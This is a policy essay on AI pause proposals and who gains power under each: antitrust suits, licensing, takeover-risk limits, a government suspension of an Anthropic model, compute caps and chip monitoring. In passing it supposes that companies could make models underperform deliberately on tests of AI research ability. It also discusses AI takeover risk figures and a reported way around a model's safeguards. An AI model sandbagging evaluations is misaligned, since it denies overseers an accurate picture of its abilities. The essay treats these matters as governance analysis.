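| No pause | 18 | 12 | Leader ahead by 6 |
| Only the leader stops | 6 | 12 | Follower ahead by 6 |
| Everyone freezes in place | 6 | 0 | Leader ahead by 6 |
| Common ceiling at the leader's present level | 6 | 6 | Level from the sixth month |

If a company with a six-month lead stops alone, the follower catches up after six months and then advances the frontier itself. A leader that wants to keep competing will resume by then, so the pause lasts six months at most, though it might last longer if the follower has been learning from the leader's models and has to slow down as it catches up. If the leader stopped completely for six weeks, which is more than Anthropic did, its lead would shrink to about four and a half months.

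A freeze in place leaves the same gap at the end as no pause at all. Bellamy's complaint is stronger if the follower has been gaining. A follower moving at one and a half times the leader's pace would catch up in a year, and a one-year freeze would delay that until the end of the second year. Until then, the leader could sell the best model and spend the income on chips.

But the leader may instead be extending its lead. If it progresses twice as fast as the follower because its own models help with the research, a 6-month lead grows to 18 months after a year without a pause. A freeze would keep the lead at 6 months. METR's finding about Anthropic makes this a realistic possibility, although followers can use AI in their research too.

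A freeze that covers only training would still let Cohere cut prices or build better products on its existing models. Bedoya's claim that rivals can no longer compete on product, quality or service when powerful companies lock up a market therefore seems too strong here. But lower prices and better products would make little difference to customers who just want the strongest model.

A common ceiling resolves most of the followers' complaint, as long as the pause lasts longer than the leader's head start. After a four-month pause, a follower that began six months behind would still be two months behind. The leader would also keep its larger stock of chips and could pull ahead again once the ceiling was lifted. However, a ceiling lets more companies reach the level of capability that originally worried people.

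A voluntary pause agreement does not hold back the frontier unless the leading company signs it. That company has the most to lose from a cap set at its own level, which would let the others catch up, so it can hold out for a freeze that stops every company where it is. A follower can refuse the freeze, but it has less leverage because the others may still find the agreement worth signing without it.

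Amodei's proposals differ on whether a pause would preserve the leading companies' advantage. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which sounds like companies would keep their relative positions. But the waiting period that Anthropic adopted in November applies only to models that advance the frontier. If every company followed such a rule, and "frontier" meant the best model in the industry, a company six months behind would not have to wait.

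### The antitrust problem

Rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly may also be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. As Huamani reports, the plaintiffs allege that the companies made an illegal deal to slow AI development, mostly on 12 September, when Sam Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. They claim that subscribers will get less for their money as a result.

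The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. They object to a group of companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* compares this to carmakers. Four carmakers are each allowed to add a safety feature before releasing a new model, but they are not allowed to agree to put off making faster cars for some years. The plaintiffs also don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

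By that standard, their evidence looks weak where they trace the coordination back to the employees' July statement, because that statement asked the government to act.

The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment the day after the filing. To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the companies had an agreement and not merely the same opinion. The companies could argue that they never agreed on anything. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing, but the specific promise Singh reports from him was to let in independent evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and then said that research was unlikely to slow. Google's run of releases that autumn suggests it wasn't bound by a pact, although cartel members sometimes cheat.

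A real agreement to pause would be much more exposed to antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, note that Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both prohibit agreements that restrict competition. They warn that US courts may not accept public benefit as a defence if they find that a scheme harms competition. To reduce the risk, they suggest that developers make their commitments independently and share news of dangerous capabilities through an auditor, without discussing plans to pause. They also advise against explicitly limiting output in ways that could profit developers. That advice is hard to reconcile with the scheme, in which developers stop releasing similar models and restrict access to old ones.

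If these precautions prevent companies from discussing with each other when to stop and resume, somebody else has to coordinate them, and the obvious candidate is the mutual auditor. The law would then push companies towards the version that gives the most power to a single private body.

The other option is for the government to authorise the cooperation. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The article also reports that Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Alaga and Schuett note that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance.

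A waiver that covered only discussions might not protect an agreement about how fast to train new models. A broader waiver would protect it, but would also give officials some control over the pause. They could attach conditions, decide which companies may take part, or withdraw the waiver. If they withdrew it, the companies would risk another lawsuit by continuing the pause together.

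## Who gains power when a government must approve new models?

Licensing avoids the antitrust problem because each company deals with the government and doesn't need to agree on anything with its rivals. Companies that have agreed to pause in an emergency keep working until someone calls a halt, whereas under a strict licence every new model is paused until the licensing authority approves it.

Approval usually involves these steps:

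1. Trigger: a rule defines which companies and models need approval, for instance by how much compute they use.
2. Safety case: the developer submits its case for taking the next step.
3. Assessment: someone outside the company tests the model and looks for holes in the argument.
4. Decision: an agency approves the step, refuses it or attaches conditions.
5. Appeal: a company that disagrees asks a court or another body to review the decision.

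Anthropic (2026) worked out many of these details in its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal aimed mainly at the US federal government. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company would see its unredacted risk report, have access to its best models, and publish a review.

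A government agency could step in if the company failed to produce the required reports, or if the evaluator was biased, unqualified or short of time or access. It could also step in if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the company, forbid it to release further covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

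Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from overreaching, which lawmakers could use in any combination. They could make the agency sue instead of issuing orders itself, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk. They could also give companies quick access to the courts and require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

This is looser than a strict licence, because a company may release a model unless the agency finds a violation. OpenAI proposed something looser still in the same month. Its blueprint for a federal law would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

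An understaffed agency would therefore have opposite effects under different laws. Under a strict licence, companies would have to wait for approval, so a government could slow AI development by cutting the agency's budget. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the same cut would let models through without a finished evaluation. Either way, whoever funds the agency has some control over the pace of AI without changing the law.

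### An approver that builds no AI

Carlsmith makes the main argument that licensing needn't concentrate control over AI. He compares it to aviation and drug regulation, where regulators approve products but don't make them. He adds that governments exist partly to solve coordination problems that private actors won't solve themselves, such as a race between AI companies. He thinks it should be illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the company has met clear safety standards, and that the safety case should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

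Carlsmith imagines companies having to meet the standard again at each new level of capability, rather than a single pause that solves the problem. The standard could also change if unapproved projects were catching up. The agency would therefore keep its power for as long as AI kept improving, but it would use that power to let companies proceed as well as to stop them.

The argument depends on the agency being outside the AI race. A civil servant who assesses safety cases may well be neutral, but the rest of the government might not be, because it also wants to use AI. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Anthropic's Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran while the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon about surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government in that position might be tempted to approve a model faster if its developer dropped its objections to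 some military use. The agency's approval would then help the government decide how others' AI was used, even though the agency built none itself.

An agency has less room for that kind of bargain if it can refuse only on a fixed list of grounds and a court can review its decisions. Carlsmith admits that many details still need to be worked out, including how to prevent regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

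### Cost and capture

Critics objected early on that licensing would favour large companies. In 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulating frontier models and listed licensing as one possible way to enforce safety standards. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied that strict licensing would concentrate power in the companies allowed to build the strongest models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought licensing wasn't feasible, partly because the cost of training a capable model kept falling.

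A compute trigger is hard to choose because the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling. At the rate of improvement Carlsmith cites, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about an eighth of that in two years, and a rule with its trigger fixed at 10^25 will no longer cover it. The government could lower the trigger, but this would bring in smaller companies that can't easily afford the approval process. Anthropic suggests it may make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities, which would cover a dangerous model however little compute it took to train. Someone would then have to test models to find out which ones needed approval.

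Revenue thresholds protect small companies more directly. Under Anthropic's proposal, a start-up that earned $100 million from AI and spent $300 million on research would be exempt even if it used 10^26 FLOP to train a model. But Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions, which typically apply below $500 million in annual revenue, spare them from higher compliance costs. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches as it tries to join the frontier companies. How much they would burden start-ups depends on who pays for the evaluation and where the threshold is, and OpenAI specified neither.

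Large companies could also shape the standards themselves. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its evaluation methods together with the companies it evaluates. Khan explains that this is appealing because the government lacks access to the models, the methods used at the frontier and much of the necessary talent. But she argues that it could acquire all three and evaluate the models itself. With only about five frontier companies, this might also be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

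Rapid AI progress makes capture easier because standards have to change often, and each revision gives the companies with the most technical knowledge another chance to influence them. Khan's remedy is the ordinary US procedure for binding rules, in which an agency has to publish a proposed change, take public comments and give reasons for its decision. Start-ups could then at least see what the large companies had asked for, although each revision would take longer.

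Some evidence suggests that companies already have influence over AI rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules through June 2026, finds that the strictest US state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This could be regulatory capture, or legislators may have preferred rules they knew companies could follow. Money may also matter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic intends to put substantial funding behind its policy proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

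The leading companies don't all want the same law. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model or reverse its release, while OpenAI's blueprint gives the evaluator no such power. If a company only wanted to burden its smaller rivals, it could have asked for expensive paperwork without offering the government a veto over its own best products.

### How safe is safe enough?

An agency that judges safety cases must also decide how much risk to accept. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this judgement makes a risk limit easier to abuse than a compute rule. Its example is a limit of about 1% per company per month, which looks precise but can involve a lot of judgement.

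The AI Futures Project's example starts when AI can fully automate coding. It supposes that companies moving at full speed would need another 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover on the way. It then supposes that safety cases could cut this risk to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that works out to roughly 1% per company per month. The figures are only an example, and the project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of making AI safe.

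If the three companies each run an independent takeover risk at the 1% monthly limit for 18 months, the chance of getting through all 54 company-months without a takeover is 0.99^54, or about 58%, so the total risk is about 42%. The same monthly limit gives very different totals if the number of companies or the length of the period changes.

| Frontier companies | Total risk after 18 months | Total risk after 30 months |
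|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 26% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 42% | 60% |
| 4 | 52% | 70% |

If the limit slowed AI development by a year, three companies that obeyed it would together run a 60% risk. To keep their combined risk at 40% over 30 months, the agency would have to cut the monthly limit to a little under 0.6%.

A rule meant to keep AI safe could give officials a reason to create a monopoly. Even if every company faces the same 1% risk limit, an agency that cares about the total risk could reduce it from 42% to 17% by licensing one company instead of three. This reason is weaker if the companies' risks overlap, for instance because they all rely on the same flawed safety method, or if the one licensed company would use its rivals' chips to take bigger risks.

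The project would base the limit on what the United States could achieve alone, and would relax it if China sped up. Whoever estimates China's progress would therefore influence how much risk American companies may take. A company that wanted a looser limit could lobby for a higher estimate without making its own models any safer.

For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic aircraft failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk of humans permanently losing control is about 14,000 times as high per hour. The project calls its limit "enormously high" but thinks companies might find even 1% extremely difficult to achieve.

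Nobody can check estimates of AI takeover risk the way aviation regulators check theirs against millions of flights. The project's proposal can't work without numerical estimates, and the project notes that the risk report by METR, the evaluator, contained none. If one assessor put a company's monthly risk at 0.5% and another put it at 2%, the equally weighted average would be 1.25% and the company would have to stop. Without the second assessor, it could continue. The project also expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe.

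Carlsmith suggests a different test, based on the harm that would occur during a delay. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he uses 0.1% as the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, he argues, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations.

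The two tests can give different results. A company whose monthly risk was stuck at 2% would fail the project's test however long it waited. On Carlsmith's reasoning, it might be time to proceed, since waiting no longer helped. He warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety for this reason. An official who could choose between the tests could justify either letting the company proceed or making it wait.

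### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Officials can also stop a model without a licensing law or a risk estimate. On 12 June 2026, two days after publishing its framework, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

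The order was an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for some export. Just Security notes that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to companies that export semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

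It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but users of Fable 5 see only its answers, not its parameters. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It might argue that the answers are covered because foreigners can use them to train a copy of the model, a practice called distillation. That argument would probably fail, according to Harvard Law Review, because the rules also exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

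The government and Anthropic also disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that this could make the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but the company refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

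On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for later models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fable 5 began to return the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations at first, and Anthropic said it would coordinate wider access with the government. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

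Commerce could therefore start this pause without notice, aim it at one company and decide when to end it. It also obtained commitments in return for ending the pause. A company that cannot offer its best products while it waits for a court has a strong reason to negotiate instead. Someone other than the company sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

Anthropic's own framework would have required much more of the government. An independent evaluator, or Anthropic itself, would have had to find a significant risk of catastrophe, and under the stricter options the agency would have had to go to court. Amazon couldn't have served as the evaluator because it is a major investor in Anthropic. But an investor has little reason to exaggerate faults in the product of a company it has invested in, so the government had some grounds for taking Amazon's report seriously.

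A real emergency might also leave no time for an independent evaluation. Anthropic allows for this with temporary measures that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. Such a rule would have let Commerce act the same evening but required it to defend its evidence soon afterwards.

### The Pentagon's designation

People suspected the order was a punishment partly because Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon. In late 2025 and early 2026, the two disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Segal calls this an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate other American technology firms. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious", and Anthropic was still fighting it in court when he wrote in mid-June. He adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order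 as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

Anthropic could still train and release models after the designation, so it wasn't a pause. But the designation shows that a government can pressure an AI company through its purchasing as well as through approval, and may do so over a disagreement unrelated to whether a model is safe to release. A licensing agency that answered to the same president would need strong protection to stay out of such a dispute.

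It isn't clear, though, that the Commerce order continued this quarrel. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, which suggests that it singled Anthropic out. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials may have been worried about cyberattacks in general and handled each company differently. Without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor anyone else can tell which explanation is right.

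### Powers written into law

Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set standards and a procedure for doing so. The White House took a different approach in an executive order of 2 June, ten days before the Fable order. According to Faegre Drinker, the executive order invites developers to give the government early access to new models but doesn't require it, and calls for a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier models. A secret process may make sense for cyber weapons, but it prevents companies from checking whether the government treats their rivals the same way.

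Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. Legislators adopted the Act two years earlier, which gave companies time to learn the rules, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

The Commission also has less reach than a frontier company's home government. If it barred a model, an American developer would lose a large market but could keep training and sell to everyone else. The US order took Fable 5 away from customers worldwide, which shows that American officials can come much closer to stopping an American company.

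US states have mostly chosen transparency over approval. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. OpenAI wants Congress to build on these laws and add an annual outside audit. Khan objects that the auditor would only check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Companies would also decide what to leave out of their public reports, under exceptions she considers broad enough to cover almost anything.

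*The Frontier Act*, a bill in Congress from Representative Trahan's office, would give outside reviewers a larger role. Licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate, as well as whether the company followed them. The government would license the verifiers instead of the models. This puts some distance between officials and decisions about any one company, though an agency that could revoke a verifier's licence would still have influence over its findings.

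A federal law could also reduce the number of authorities involved. OpenAI wants it to replace state rules on frontier safety, so that companies face a single set of requirements. Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state laws before CAISI has working evaluation methods, neither level of government will be able to enforce much for some time. Anthropic would accept federal law displacing state law only for specific functions, such as testing models, and only if the federal law was at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. If the states kept their powers, companies would face more paperwork, but a federal administration couldn't protect a favoured developer alone, because the developer might still have to comply with California's rules.

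## Who gains power when computing power is capped?

A compute cap replaces an official's judgement about a model with a numerical limit. The limit applies to a company and its rivals alike, and each can usually work out for itself whether it complies.

The simplest cap limits the size of single training runs. It constrains only companies that can afford runs above the limit, and it doesn't restrict most of their research compute. This is why Calero would cap each company's yearly research compute and keep the limit on single runs only as a backstop. Without the backstop, a company could put its whole yearly allowance into one run. The backstop also makes cheating harder, since a giant training run is harder to disguise as computing done for customers than small experiments are.

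Calero's tax on research compute would spare small companies, but among the large ones it would favour those with the most money. Calero concedes that the companies willing to pay most may also be doing the riskiest work, and that the tax would slow them less as AI becomes more profitable. A government could spend the revenue on preparing for AI's effects, but if it came to depend on the money, it would have a reason to let the research continue.

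Under the AI Futures Project's compute rule, each company would use 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for improving its models. If the customers' share were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause, because companies would have to leave idle any chips that customers didn't need. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise a company could sell computing time to an outside firm, have that firm produce training data with it, and buy the data back.

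These rules have different effects on the gap between companies. Suppose companies A, B and C have 400, 200 and 100 units of compute, and each would normally use half of it for research. The table shows how much compute each could still use to improve its models.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Cap on single training runs only | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Yearly research cap of 80 units | 80 | 80 | 50 |
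| Shares of 70% and 25% | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The yearly cap brings A down to B's level and doesn't affect C, much like a common ceiling. Calero notes that such caps bind only the leaders and let more followers catch up, which makes some risks worse. The shares slow everyone far more but leave A with four times as much research compute as C, so they are closer to a freeze in place. A would probably prefer shares to a cap of equal severity, even though it would have to publish the results of 100 units of safety research while C published the results of 25.

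As an alternative to shares, the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only once at least nine months have passed since it finished training. This would hold companies back little while progress was slow, and much more once each model was far better than the last. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. Customers would also probably get new models before the developer could use them for its own research.

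A follower might gain from this rule. It could rent the leader's nine-month-old model and do its research with the same tool as the leader, if the leader was willing to rent it out for that purpose. Without the rule, the leader can use its newest models for research before anyone else has access to them.

### Who chooses the number

The AI Futures Project overstates how well a uniform compute rule protects a company from a hostile government. In the example above, officials who knew how much compute each company had could set a yearly cap of 150 units so that it bound only A. They couldn't use a uniform cap to stop C while letting A continue, though they could do so with a licence. A cap that targets the largest company may also be easier to justify in public than one that targets a critic of the government.

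The number also has to change as AI does. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares to match. Whoever designs the tests would influence how fast companies may develop AI. Companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on tests of AI research, although the project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by giving the models extra training on such tasks.

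An official who could revise a cap every month without giving reasons would have nearly as much power as a licensing authority. To limit this power, Calero suggests automatic triggers or a schedule of limits set in advance, which would hold unless someone overrode it. A company could then plan around the schedule, but would still have to worry about who could override it and on what grounds.

Calero would also raise a company's research cap if an authority approved its safety case for faster progress. This gives companies a reason to invest in safety, but two companies of the same size could have different caps because an official found one's safety case more convincing. Under the nine-month rule, auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research.

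Even measuring research compute requires judgement, since companies spread it over many experiments. Inspectors can roughly estimate it by subtracting the compute that serves customers from a company's total. Calero would count failed runs and the production of training data as research, along with any other computing the company controls that helps its research. That still leaves doubtful cases, such as AI the company uses in its finance department. A company might also split into several firms to get several caps, so someone would have to decide which firms count as one. Tax authorities deal with similar questions, and a court can review a decision about accounts more easily than one about whether a model is safe enough.

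### Halting data centres

Governments can also limit compute by stopping the construction of data centres. Calero objects that this would also hold back specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little risk. A halt also favours companies whose data centres are already running, because they can keep using them while rivals cannot build their own to catch up.

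The power gained from a halt on construction depends on who orders it. A governor with the legal authority could start and end a halt alone, and could offer each developer an exception in return for something. But the order would apply only within the state, so developers could build in another one.

A local council has even less reach. If a company needs only one site, any council with suitable land can end the halt by approving it. If 100 such councils each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that they would all refuse would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The real chance would be higher because councils copy one another, and a company that needs many sites is easier to stop. But a council that objects to noise or water use may drop its objection once the developer fixes those problems, whatever the data centre is for.

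Congress could halt construction everywhere. Doing so would normally take a majority in both houses and the president's signature, so no one person could impose the halt. Unless the law contained an end date, lifting the halt would take the same steps, and a small group in Congress might be able to keep it in force long after most members wanted to end it.

### How long a cap holds

A cap weakens as methods improve, even if every known company obeys it. If the leader has paused, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up once methods are ten times as efficient. This takes about 27 months (8 × log₂(10)) if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as in the 2024 estimate that Carlsmith uses.

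How quickly the compute needed falls is very uncertain. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year in *The Closing Window* (2026), his paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months to catch up with a tenth of the compute | Months with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
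| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 27 | 53 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 31 |
| 60-fold | 7 | 13 |

The table assumes that the secret project starts with the leader's methods, that its compute stays the same, and that methods keep improving at the old rate, which they probably wouldn't during a pause. But a project that doubled its compute every year would need about 16 months instead of 27. It could also use whatever other companies published, including the safety research that the AI Futures Project wants them to publish.

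A cap may not apply to rivals abroad, who could then exceed it openly. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if only the United States halted. If Chinese companies weren't under the same cap, the United States would probably have to loosen it by then, whatever the state of safety research.

To keep a capability out of reach for longer, a government has to lower the cap and monitor smaller groups of chips. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. If a forbidden model takes 10,000 chips today and that number halves every eight months, it would take 1,250 chips after two years and about 55 after five. If the number fell sixfold each year, it would take about 280 chips after two years and about one after five. Inspectors could begin with a few huge data centres, but they would eventually have to check universities and ordinary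 offices. The inspecting authority would learn more about more people each time the cap fell.

The alternative is to slow the improvement in methods. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on AI research. Governments could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He believes this is possible because few people can advance the frontier, but some of them might move to countries that don't cooperate. Controls on people would also be much less useful once AI could do the research itself.

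Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could enforce research limits at home, since governments already prohibit some research on biological and chemical weapons. Finding every secret project in a rival country would be much harder, and he thinks it would take far scarier surveillance than monitoring chips would. He expects a large group of countries could make a compute limit work for at least a few years, but doubts it would last for decades. A government that wants a short pause therefore needs much less power over its citizens than one that wants a long pause.

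### What governments might lose by waiting

Barnett worries that governments will decide to stop AI development only after they have lost the means to do so. Chips may spread to places that inspectors can't find, or companies may learn to train models across many small sites. Society may also become so dependent on AI, or AI companies so influential, that politicians can't impose a halt.

Barnett worries most that someone will train a catastrophically dangerous model before training is capped. Training takes thousands of chips, but running the finished model takes only a few, so a cap on training would no longer help. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure other countries, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Companies make many copies during training, and the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett rates the creation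 of such a model, along with improvements in methods, as almost impossible to reverse. He thinks governments could more easily undo political obstacles, such as company lobbying or a refusal to admit inspectors.

Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now and require new ones to report their location. He also recommends that they keep chip production in few places and discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. He says these steps would cost little and wouldn't halt anything.

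Caps on computing would shift power immediately. A start-up that is allowed only to rent chips depends on a cloud company, which may also be its competitor. And if chip production stays concentrated, the few countries that control it can cut off everyone else's supply.

Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. Calero raises the opposite concern that a government with a tool for slowing AI will use it even when another tool would be better. Unlike a registration law, which a legislature can repeal, a dangerous model cannot be recalled once people have copied it. This favours Barnett's basic measures, such as a chip register. It is a weaker argument for restricting who may own chips, because an industry that has reorganised around a few cloud companies may be hard to open up again.

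### The argument over surveillance

Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would go much further. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and data centres that train AI would publish basic information such as the size of their training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the United States should be able to confirm that at least 98.5% of China's chips are at sites it can audit, and China would have similar knowledge of American chips. Remote switches, which raise separate questions about power, would come later.

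Critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the plan to US rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register, accept inspections and prove that their premises are secure. Pharmacies must also enter each sale into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Alexander says the system causes endless paperwork and occasional severe shortages but hasn't made the country a police state. He expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about average to the most strictly regulated 5% of US industries, though his estimates and those of an expert he asked varied widely.

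Most people would never deal with the inspectors. Alexander says an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, costs about $40,000, so people don't have them in their laptops. He cites Plan A's estimate that training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest training run so far across separate sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

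The comparison with medicines is convincing for the first years of a cap but less so for later ones, because chips become more effective at training AI as methods improve, while a medicine's strength stays the same. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the same chips can do almost three times as much each year. Matching today's frontier models would then take only about 1% of the world's devices after two years, which is still far too many to link up secretly, but the number would keep falling. Under Plan A, if production of consumer hardware approached twice its present level, governments might limit it through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign their chips so that they couldn't train AI. Consumers still wouldn't need a licence, but the controls would extend to the companies that make their phones.

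Alexander also argues that the US government already regulates chips this way. He lists five requirements, including checks on chipmakers' customers and on those customers' own customers, and says the Trump administration enacted all of them in January 2026. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is much narrower and covers only exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. It also loosened the previous policy, under which officials refused such exports by default. They now consider them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions.

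Those conditions resemble Alexander's list. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out the chips, it needs permission to pass models trained on them to undisclosed users. An independent American laboratory has to check every shipment, but it may test only a sample of the chips. None of this applies to an American company that buys chips for use in the United States. The rule shows that officials know how to write such requirements, but it provides little evidence about whether Americans would accept them for themselves.

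The US rule on chip exports to China also shows how much discretion officials can have even when a rule sets numerical limits. For each type of chip, an exporter may send China at most half as much computing power as it has shipped to US customers. But an exporter that meets this limit and all the others gets only a review, and officials can still refuse. They can also disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason". The bureau adopted the rule without asking for public comments, as US export law allows.

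Alexander adds that AI companies already monitor their users. He cites reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities about a user who went on to kill eight people in Canada. Plan A would have consumer AI services keep no data about their users, which could improve privacy in that respect. A government that adopted the inspections without this protection would gain power over companies without improving users' privacy.

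### No new open-weight models

Plan A would stop large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 because developers can't enforce safeguards on them. Alexander expects open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Nobody would search people's computers for old models, but he calls the ban a genuine loss of freedom.

That lack of control also protects users. No company could switch off a model on its customers' own computers the way Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June. People who run a model themselves can also keep their questions private, and small firms can offer the same privacy to others. Without new open-weight models, anyone who wanted the latest AI would depend on a company that could cut them off, and on the government that regulates the company.

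The ban would also give governments more power to tax AI. Calero notes that open-weight models limit how much governments can tax AI use, because businesses will switch to models they run themselves if the tax gets too high.

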